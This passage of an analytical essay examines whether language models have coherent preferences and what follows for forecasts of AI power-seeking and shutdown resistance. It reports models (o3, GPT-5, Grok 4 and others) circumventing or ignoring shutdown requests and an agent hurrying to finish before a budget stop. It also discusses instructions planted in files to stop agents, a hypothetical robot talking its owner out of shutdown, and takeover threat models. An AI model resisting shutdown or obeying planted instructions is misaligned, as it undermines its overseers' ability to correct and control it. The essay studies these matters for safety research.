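- Free answers: when asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

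Mazeika and colleagues interpret the growing consistency as a form of completeness. But models sometimes answered "A" whichever outcome came first. The researchers averaged the answers across both orders, which gave an even split, and treated that as indifference. This made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices, which supports interpreting the split as indifference. A preferential gap would also produce an even split, and the two can be distinguished only by slightly improving one option and checking whether the model then prefers it.

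One of their results points away from coherence. They offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum up to 60 months later. As models became more capable, a hyperbolic curve fit their discounting of later money more closely, and an exponential curve fit it less closely. Mazeika and colleagues take this to mean that the models care considerably about the long term. But hyperbolic discounting, unlike exponential discounting, can also make an agent reverse its choices as time passes. Suppose an agent values a sum due in t months at the sum divided by (1 + 0.1t). It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in six months, which is worth $938 to it. If both payments are two years further away, they are worth $294 and $375, so it prefers the $1,500. Two years later it will prefer the $1,000 again. If it started with a claim to the $1,000, a trader could charge it to swap for the $1,500, then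 charge it again two years later to swap back.

### Does coherence grow with scale?

Some researchers expected the opposite of what Mazeika and colleagues found. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess" hypothesis, that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. His evidence was a small, informal survey in which some people ranked a list of animals, humans, organisations and AI systems by intelligence, and others ranked the same list by how coherently they behave. The entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the survey measured impressions, and people may know of more inconsistencies in a government than in an ant.

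The 2026 experiments by Hägele and colleagues gave the hypothesis some support. The random share of models' errors grew with longer reasoning, and larger models were more consistent only on easier questions. These experiments measured whether a model gave the same answers when it repeated a task, while Mazeika and colleagues measured whether its preferences were consistent with one another, so both trends could be real.

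The ladder experiment by Ajayi and colleagues directly challenges the claim about preferences. They compared seven increasingly attractive versions of an outcome with a fixed alternative and checked whether a model's preference for the outcome ever fell as it improved. Averaged over 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences had no such drop. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best, at 80.1%. The small Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.0%, slightly more than the much newer GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

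Reasoning affected scores more than model size did within the GPT-5.4 family, but it didn't help every model. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by four percentage points and lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time on average. A model could therefore prefer version 5 to version 4, yet choose version 4 over a third outcome more often than it chose version 5 over that same outcome.

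The test is strict, since one small dip counts as a failure. A model that chose the seven versions 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 48%, 75% and 90% of the time would fail because of the drop from 50% to 48%. The test can also be too easy, since a model that always chose the outcome over the alternative, however bad the version, would pass with seven identical scores. The win rates of Claude Opus 4.6 were notably flat, so its high score may partly reflect lopsided comparisons.

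Ajayi and colleagues argue that the failures are more than noise because they were much more common on some subjects. With reasoning, models passed 89% of the tests about life and species but only 39% of those about personal freedom. This argument is weak because the first figure comes from only four ladders and the second from three, and noise would also cause more failures on any subject where the choices were close.

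These results are consistent with the high accuracy of fitted rankings, because most pairs of outcomes are far apart and a rough ranking predicts most choices. The ladders test small improvements, which many models' rankings are too coarse to distinguish.

### Adding an option that nobody should want

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested 12 models on choices between investment portfolios. The prompt gave only each portfolio's average return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning.

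When a model preferred portfolio A to B and B to C, it also preferred A to C in at least 95.7% of cases for 11 of the 12 models, and in 85.7% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Guessing would give 50%. Every model also preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk whenever one was available.

For most models, one simple utility function described these choices well:

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where μ is the average return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. All 12 models were risk-averse, but by different amounts. Suppose one portfolio returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 8% with a standard deviation of 30%. The function favours the safer one if β is above 3/839, or about 0.0036. Qwen3 8B, with a β of 0.0031, should take the riskier portfolio, and Ministral 3 8B, with 0.0114, should take the safer one.

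The models did much worse when the researchers added a third portfolio that was clearly inferior to both of the others. A stable utility function would leave the odds between the original two unchanged. (This condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, is different from the independence axiom, which concerns mixing gambles.) The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 using

2 / (1 + e^|D|)

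where D is the change in the logarithm of the odds. The average scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. A score of 0.122 is what a model would get if the extra portfolio changed the odds by a factor of about 15, while 0.920 corresponds to a change of about 17%.

Even if an irrelevant option changes the odds by a factor of 15, a model may still usually choose the same portfolio. If it chooses A over B 99.9% of the time, dividing the odds by 15 still leaves it choosing A 98.5% of the time. If it chooses A 60% of the time, the same change reduces that to 9%. In these models, an irrelevant option mainly affects choices that were already close, whereas the purchasing software had a rule that made it choose a different machine when a third was offered.

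The same study shows that developers can train a model to follow a chosen utility function. The researchers set β to 0.0045 and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the odds that this value implied. On portfolios it hadn't seen in training, the model's choices implied a β of 0.00456. This is good evidence that training can produce near-maximising behaviour on one kind of problem. The study didn't test whether the trained model would show the same attitude to risk on other problems, such as choosing medical treatments.

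### Reversing the order of the options

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test to moral choices. They described a violation of each of seven moral principles, including fairness, loyalty and care for people's physical safety. Five models, with reasoning switched off, judged which violation was worse in each of the 21 possible pairs. The researchers repeated this at six levels of severity and with each pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of 21 choices across the five models.

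They read the probabilities that a model assigned to the answers "1" and "2" directly, so they didn't need repeated sampling. They then asked whether each set fitted three descriptions:

| Description | Sets that fitted |
|---|---|
| One ranking, with the higher-ranked violation at least 50% likely to win every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, with the higher-ranked violation at least 90% likely to win every pair | 8 of 60 |
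| A random mixture of rankings | 13 of 60 |

If coin flips decided all 21 pairs, the choices would fit a single ranking only about 0.24% of the time (7!/2²¹). The first figure is well above that, so the models' choices had a lot of structure within each set.

The last row applies to the method of Mazeika and colleagues because their fitted utilities are one kind of random mixture, in which each draw ranks all the outcomes. No such mixture can exactly reproduce the choices in the other 47 sets, though some of the failures could be tiny. For example, if a language model always picks X over Y and Y over Z, then every ranking in the mixture must put X above Z, so the set fails even if the model picks X over Z 98% of the time.

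Reversing the order of the options disrupted the results more. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level, it changed the ranking or, where there was no ranking, the pattern of violations. Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven violations in one order and second from last in the other. Not all the changes were this large, since one close pair switching places is enough to alter a ranking. GPT-5.2 was the most stable model, but even its results changed at three of the six severity levels.

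Order effects also make it risky to test transitivity by showing each pair of options in only one order. If X always appears before Y and Z, and Y always appears before Z, a model that always picks the first option will produce a perfectly transitive ranking, whatever the options are.

Averaging over both orders removes this problem but creates another. Suppose a model chooses among three options as follows:

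| | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks X over Y | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Picks Y over Z | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Picks X over Z | 30% | 90% | 60% |

In the original order, the model prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. In the reversed order, its preferences form a cycle in the opposite direction. But the averages give a single ranking of X, then Y, then Z. Wasson and colleagues found something similar. After they averaged each model's choices over severity levels and orders, four of the five models each fitted a single ranking. For at least three of these four, that ranking matched none of the rankings from the model's separate sets.

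When a model's choices depend on the order in which options are presented, an accurate average ranking is weaker evidence that the model has a stable set of values. Averaging over both orders is still useful if the model favours one position only when it has no strong preference, because the average correctly shows a tie. But if its strong preferences also reverse, averaging hides the reversal. Researchers can tell which is happening by reporting the results for each order separately.

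The wording of a question can matter too. Qwen3 8B's transitivity score in the portfolio study ranged from 90.1% to 95.7% across three versions of the prompt. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested several Llama models on five sets of gambles, using six question formats for each set. Only Llama 3 8B Instruct failed both of the paper's statistical tests of transitivity. Mazeika and colleagues found that translating questions into other languages, adding typing errors or relabelling the options had little effect on GPT-4o's fitted utilities. But they note that GPT-4o may deny valuing some nationalities above others when asked directly, while its choices imply that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

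### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

A ranking of outcomes predicts an AI agent's behaviour much better if the agent also acts on it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, act on their rankings. They first fitted a separate ranking for each model in each of four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving different animals, and political policies. The rankings predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 94.4%, and the lowest accuracy was 88.9%.

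The models then wrote essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. The prompt described a competition and said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Each model did the same task twice, once for an outcome in the top third of its ranking and once for one in the bottom third. A panel of three AI judges, who saw neither outcome, picked the better of the two entries.

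| Comparison | How often the first version won | Model–task combinations with a clear gain |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The models did better work when asked for more effort, and the judges recognised it. The size of the gap between the two outcomes made no difference either, and the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a contest with no stated prize. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't change the result.

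This is hard to reconcile with a model that maximises its fitted utility function and believes the prompt. If it prefers saving 1,000 people to saving nobody, and better writing improves the chances of saving them, it should write as well as it can without anyone urging it to. The models did respond to some of the causes. When the sponsor's cause was harmful, their work got worse, winning only 40.5% of comparisons with work for a contest that had no sponsor. This is evidence against the explanation that they didn't believe in the sponsor.

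Context-triggered rules could explain this pattern. A model might have learned to try harder when a user asks for its best work, and to hold back when the purpose is harmful, without learning any rule that links effort to its own preferences. A utility function that weighted avoiding harm heavily and other outcomes lightly would also explain the drop in quality, but it wouldn't explain why the models didn't do their best work when the cause was good.

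Preferences do seem to influence some other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' donation advice and refusals were consistent with their preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Giving advice resembles the original multiple-choice test because the model is again comparing outcomes, whereas writing a better essay to bring about an outcome requires the model to treat that outcome as a goal.

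Training a model on stated choices may not make its behaviour match them more closely either. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to choose between outcomes as a simulated citizens' assembly would. The model's agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But when asked open questions, it named its own highest-ranked option 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6% before training.

Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models, because of the cost. A contest described in a prompt is also very different from a long task in which an agent controls money or files, so their result doesn't rule out that models pursue preferred outcomes in such tasks.

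### Looking for a money pump

None of these experiments shows a model losing anything because of its inconsistency. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) comes closer to a money pump. It gives a model a problem involving several resources and asks which resource it prefers in each pair. If the answers contain a cycle, it asks the model whether it wants to change its preferences to remove the cycle. This tests whether a model would choose to repair itself, which the argument about self-modification depends on. But the test doesn't offer the model a series of trades, so it can't show whether the model would keep paying or notice that it was losing money.

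A simple experiment could test whether a model's bias towards one answer label can make it lose money. The experimenter would give the model £10 and a £20 voucher for one shop, then repeatedly offer to swap its voucher for one of the same value at a similar shop, for a fee of one penny. If the model tends to answer "A" when two options are nearly equal, the experimenter would always label the swap "A". A model that accepts every time will lose a penny per round and gain nothing. The portfolio study found that models reliably reject a clearly worse option, but the smallest differences it tested were one percentage point of return and five points of standard deviation. A penny on a £20 voucher is a much smaller difference, so the tendency to answer "A" might outweigh it.

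The experiment should compare a model that can see its earlier trades with one that can't. It should also include a version with a prompt that tells the model to protect its balance, because a model that does well only with that instruction may be following a rule the instruction triggers.

### Telling context-triggered rules from noise

Results differ partly because the tests differ. Models look most coherent when researchers use one question format, average over repeated answers and record only stated preferences. They look less coherent when researchers vary the options or the order, and less coherent still when researchers measure how well a model works to get what it prefers. But these inconsistencies are evidence for context-triggered rules only if the model's choices shift in the same direction whenever the same context returns.

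To separate the effect of a context from arbitrary effects of wording, researchers need to test many wordings of the same choice in each context. Ajayi and colleagues used a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer each time it sees the same text. This removes the randomness of sampling, but the model may still react arbitrarily to a particular phrase, and repeating the prompt will then only reproduce that reaction.

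Suppose a purchasing assistant must choose between saving its owner an hour and saving £20. Researchers put the choice to it in 100 wordings while it is buying groceries and in 100 more while it is booking travel. Two assistants might behave like this:

| | Chooses the hour: groceries | Chooses the hour: travel | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy assistant | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Context-driven assistant | 30% | 90% | 60% |

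A test that pooled all 200 answers would find no difference between the two assistants. If choosing the hour counts as 1 and choosing the money as 0, both sets of answers have a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. For the context-driven assistant, 0.09 of this comes from the difference between the two contexts and 0.15 from variation within them, so context accounts for 37.5% of the variance, compared with none for the noisy assistant.

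The researchers could then predict the assistants' answers to new wordings. Using a single utility function, they would predict that both assistants always choose the hour, and they would be right 60% of the time. If they made a separate prediction for each context, they would be right 80% of the time for the context-driven assistant, but still only 60% for the noisy one. As with any context-dependent utility function, they would have to name the contexts in advance.

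The context-driven assistant might still have one utility function, if an hour saved on a journey is worth more to its owner than an hour saved on shopping. The test proposed for the cleaning robot, which had to choose its night setting at noon, would also work here if the assistant had to make the travel choice while still buying groceries. If it chose to save the hour 90% of the time, that would mean it values travel time consistently, while 30% would mean that its current context is driving the choice.

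A further check would be to let the assistant buy an hour for £21 in one context and sell an hour for £19 in the other, assuming the £1 differences don't affect its choices. Whenever it does both, its owner loses £2 and gains no time. The noisy assistant would do both 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of the time, whichever context it bought in. The context-driven assistant would do both 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of the time if it bought while booking travel and sold while buying groceries, but only 0.3 × 0.1 = 3% of the time the other way round.

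Existing experiments cover only parts of such a test. Mazeika and colleagues placed long software-engineering tasks before their questions and found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed. This is evidence that the models' values don't shift with every change of context. But the software tasks were unrelated to the outcomes in the questions, so they were unlikely to trigger a rule about those outcomes. A better test would ask about the same outcomes in contexts where developers had trained the model to behave differently, such as giving medical advice and writing fiction.

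## What follows for predictions that AI will seek power or resist shutdown?

Suppose a warehouse robot's only aim is to deliver as many parcels as possible this year, and it delivers 100 a day. If its owner switches it off after 100 days, it will miss 265 days of work, or 26,500 parcels. The robot could avoid that loss by disabling the off switch, and could deliver even more by getting money for a second robot. Its aim therefore gives it a reason to do both, even though nobody gave it a desire to survive or be rich. Most other aims that take time would have the same result, which is why Omohundro expected almost any self-improving system to protect itself and acquire resources.

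Maximising expected utility is neither necessary nor sufficient for resisting shutdown. A robot that gets a utility of 1 for switching itself off when asked, and 0 for anything else, maximises expected utility and never resists. A robot that judges each option only by its worst possible result violates the independence axiom, so it does not maximise expected utility, but it will still disable its off switch if that improves the worst result.

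The prediction that an AI will seek power or resist shutdown depends on the AI having a lasting goal that concerns the future. A robot that cares only about today's parcels gains nothing by running tomorrow, and one whose goal changes from parcels on Monday to tidy shelves on Tuesday may abandon Monday's plan halfway through.

Whether an agent resists shutdown also depends on its other goals. Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that staying in operation may serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them together. A request to shut down is also evidence that something is wrong. Suppose a robot counts a warehouse fire as equivalent to losing a million parcels, and its owner's request to shut down raises its estimate of the risk that it will cause a fire from 0.1% to 10%. The expected loss from carrying on rises from 1,000 parcels to 100,000, so the robot now prefers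 to stop, but only because it cares about fires.

### Would a dangerous aim last long enough?

If these predictions depend on an AI having a lasting aim, agents with context-dependent utilities might be safer. A 2026 version of this argument starts by counting the ways an agent could rank outcomes across contexts. Three outcomes can be ranked in six ways, so across ten contexts there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible combinations of rankings. Only six of them use the same ranking in every context, so an agent with randomly assigned rankings would almost certainly want different things in different contexts.

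One argument against these predictions is that training need not give an agent a goal that stays the same across situations. If the best route to D runs from A through B and C, an agent can follow it perfectly by wanting B when it is at A, C when it is at B, and D when it is at C. An agent that tried to take over the world would keep entering situations unlike its training, where its wants are most likely to change, so it would probably lose interest before it finished.

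Some people say that Yudkowsky's forecasts assume a "monomaniacal" AI. He replies that the number of things a superintelligence wants is irrelevant, since one that wants paperclips and staples will behave just like one that wants only paperclips. He is right about that, because an agent that gives fixed weights to 100 things has one utility function and needs resources as much as an agent that wants one thing. But the 2026 argument is about whether the weights stay the same when the context changes, which his reply doesn't address.

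The argument also depends too heavily on how likely the agent is to keep its aim at each step. If that chance is 99%, the agent's chance of keeping its aim through a 500-step plan is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If it is 99.9%, the result is about 61%. Nobody has measured the per-step chance for a plan of this kind. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, which may be wrong because a context such as "the job isn't finished" can last for the whole plan.

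The agent may also need only a few steps. If it could write a program that permanently pursued its current aim, and this took five steps, then at the lower rate it would have a 95% chance of finishing. Developers also run many copies of the same model. If 1,000 copies each had an independent 0.7% chance of completing the long plan, at least one would almost certainly succeed. And a change of aim doesn't necessarily undo earlier progress, because money or computer access gained for one purpose is useful for the next.

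The counting step is weak because training doesn't pick utility functions at random. Fine-tuning on insecure code, for instance, changed a model's answers on many unrelated subjects. Thorstad makes the same objection to a pessimistic argument by Krakovna and Kramar (2023), who assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. They concluded that it would probably avoid shutdown in some unfamiliar situations. Thorstad replies that someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes won't steal an albino one just because it is new to them. If his objection is good, it also applies to the optimistic count.

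An agent whose aims change with context is less likely to pursue a long, single-minded plan. But its good aims are just as liable to change, so an agent that is careful in every context its developers tested might stop being careful in a new one.

### Seeking power without maximising anything

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, argue that the tendency to keep options open doesn't depend on maximising. Their first example is the video game Pac-Man. A ghost kills the player if he goes left, but if he goes right he can finish at a cherry or an apple. Suppose these three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death ranks highest in two of the six possible orders, so a maximiser survives under the other four. For each order that favours death, swapping death's utility with that of either fruit gives an order that favours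 survival.

The same count works for any decision procedure with a setting that can redirect it in this way. Turner and Tadepalli call such procedures "retargetable". If every setting that leads to outcome set A has n rearrangements that lead to set B, with no overlap between the rearrangements of different settings, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. Several procedures that maximise nothing qualify:

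- One picks an outcome at random, so it survives two times in three whatever the setting.
- Another has a dial numbered from 1 to 6, and goes to the ghost only if the dial is at 1.

A "stubborn" procedure that always goes to the ghost doesn't qualify, because no setting changes what it does.

A finished set of rules usually can't be retargeted. The warehouse robot's three rules, for example, have no setting that would direct it toward something else. But Turner and Tadepalli apply the retargetability condition to the process that produces an agent's policy, and training can easily meet it. If rewarding deliveries produces one set of rules and rewarding clean floors produces another, the process is retargetable even though each robot it produces just follows rules.

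Whether an agent tends towards survival also depends on what training can change about it. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five actions. Suppose that only climbing down a ladder avoids immediate death. If training could change only which action the agent took first, most choices would kill the player, because four of the five actions are fatal. If training could aim the agent at any later screen of the game, most choices would keep the player alive, because nearly all those screens can be reached only by surviving. So an agent with a set of reflexes need not tend towards survival, but one whose rules have been linked by training into long routes towards chosen results probably would.

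Whether a trained agent will seek power depends on how good the training algorithm is. DQN, an older algorithm, never learned to leave the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, so none of the rewards considered could have led it anywhere else. Turner and Tadepalli expect that agents trained with better algorithms will be easier to redirect by changing the reward, and therefore more likely to seek power.

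Their theorem counts settings, but developers don't choose settings at random and could pick one of the minority that lead an agent to accept shutdown. "Power" here also means access to many future states, which an agent can gain by doing something as harmless as leaving a room. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that avoiding shutdown would lead to catastrophe only if the agent also saw disempowering humanity as necessary for staying on.

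### Training an agent not to care how long it runs

Thornley proposes keeping an agent's aims but removing its preference for a later shutdown. He says earlier attempts to design an agent that accepts shutdown failed because they considered only complete preferences. If a delivery robot is indifferent between early and late shutdown, the chance to deliver one extra parcel will make it prefer late shutdown, and it may resist being shut down early. If it has a preferential gap between the two, it prefers neither, even when late shutdown comes with an extra parcel. The parcel then gives it no incentive to resist.

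Thornley therefore wants agents that have preferences only between lives of the same length. He argues that, with some further conditions, such an agent would never pay a cost just to change its chances of shutting down at one time or another. Suppose its owner wants to switch it off after one day:

| | Parcels if it stops after day 1 | Parcels if it stops after day 2 | Chance of reaching day 2 |
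|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 10 | 30 | 10% |
| Resist | 9 | 29 | 90% |

Resisting gives 27 parcels on average, and allowing shutdown gives 12, so a maximiser resists. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each stopping time. The effort of resisting reduces the number of parcels by one in both columns, so the agent allows shutdown. It acts as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it stops.

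To train this, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, put agents in small grids where they collect coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. Each agent plays the same grid repeatedly without remembering earlier rounds. In round i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is 0.9, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length of life, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a life of this length. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent has chosen the long one in all four rounds so far. In round five, the long life multiplies its reward by 0.9², or 0.81, and the short one by 0.9⁻², or 1.23. The agent would do best to alternate, but without a memory it can't, so it learns to choose at random. Dividing by m removes the advantage of a long life with more coins in it.

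*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* had reported success with simple agents in 2025. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks and tested them on new grids. The networks collected 74–75% of the coins available in the lifespan they chose, which was 11% or 18% better than conventionally trained networks, depending on the algorithm. They also chose fairly randomly between lifespans, scoring 0.75 and 0.77 on a scale where 1 is an even split between two.

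A later account of the project, also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, describes a more important test on two small language models. The models were trained on choices between definite lifetimes, then tested on gambles like the one in the table, in which delaying shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score for every stopping time.

| | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
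|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of paying to delay shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Prompts where this was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

This is encouraging because the models had not trained on gambles, but a 23% or 30% chance is well above the zero chance that the theory predicts. Llama also became reluctant to delay shutdown in control tests where a delay improved the score for every stopping time, and where it should choose the delay under Thornley's principle. It may have learned something closer to "leave shutdown alone" than the intended pattern of preferences.

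Thorstad's main objection is that what makes the agents safer also makes them perform worse. Suppose an agent can collect two coins in a short life or 100 in a long one. A conventional agent collects 100. An agent that chooses each life half the time averages 51, yet gets the maximum score for usefulness, because the measure only compares lives of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't usefulness in the ordinary sense.

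Thornley answers that capable agents outside such grids will never be certain how long they will run, whatever they do, so they will choose between gambles and can still invest for the future. But he accepts that they may be reckless. If stealing earns the user £2 today and honest work earns £1, and tomorrow's income is the same either way, the agent steals even if this makes a shutdown tonight very likely. He replies that the agent's owner can then switch it off and retrain it.

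The pattern of preferences also doesn't rule out the agent building other agents that resist shutdown. Thornley expects it not to use extra resources to hide them, which would make them easier to catch. It is still unclear whether developers can instil the pattern more reliably than good aims. If they can't, the proposal is of little use as a failsafe.

### Putting shutdown first

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues that a solution must also give shutdown commands strict priority over every other task. Barrington (2023) develops a similar idea in *Absolutist AI*, where an agent first satisfies its duties and considers other benefits only to break ties. Such an agent may prefer that nobody press the off button, but it has duties not to interfere and to comply.

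Barrington rounds the expected violation of an agent's duties so that strict priorities don't paralyse the agent. If a delivery robot rounds expected injuries to the nearest 0.01, a one in 1,000 chance of hurting someone on a trip rounds to zero, and the robot can deliver the parcel. But over 1,000 such trips it would injure one person on average, so Barrington suggests rounding more finely as the risks add up.

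Because the agent still prefers to keep running, it has a motive to look for loopholes. For example, a robot with a duty not to touch its shutdown button might talk its owner out of pressing it. Thornley's approach is meant to remove that motive, but it requires the agent to have much stranger preferences.

### Resisting shutdown without wanting to survive

Some current models already ignore requests to stop. Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown 88–95% of the time. When the researchers told them to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining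 more clearly how to shut down, which suggests it came more from conflicting instructions than from a wish to survive.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested a much wider range of situations. They inserted requests to stop into recordings of AI agents at work, using six wordings and ten points in each of 150 tasks or conversations. The seven models they tested could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine. Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the source of the tasks, but the averages conceal large differences:

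- Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 0.9% of cases on one set of programming tasks and 11.7% on another.
- On the second set, its rate fell from 21.6% near the start of a task to 2.9% near the end. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate on the first set rose from 1.6% to 6.1%.
- Fable 5 always complied on the second set when it could check signatures, but carried on in 23% of cases when it couldn't.

A model with a steady desire to keep running would have little reason to vary like this, unless it was hiding the desire in some situations. Context-triggered rules explain the variation better. In some responses, models put the task first or pointed out that it was nearly finished, while in others they treated the request as suspicious. When Kimi K3 was told to stop because of a budget limit, it took this as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Biyani and colleagues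 note that these are only the models' stated reasons. A lasting aim of finishing tasks could also explain some of them.

Rules that make an agent easier to stop can also make it stop when it shouldn't. When the researchers hid unauthorised stop requests in files that the agents read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, while Qwen never did.

A rule can also do serious harm without any overall goal behind it, if something triggers it in a situation nobody tested. The warehouse robot stops whenever a person is within two metres. During a fire, it might stop in a doorway and block the exit because people keep crowding round it. A software agent might have the rule "if another program is holding up the job, close it". That is sensible when the other program has frozen, but if it is the program operators use to shut the agent down, the rule disables their off switch, even though the agent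 has no preference about whether it keeps running.
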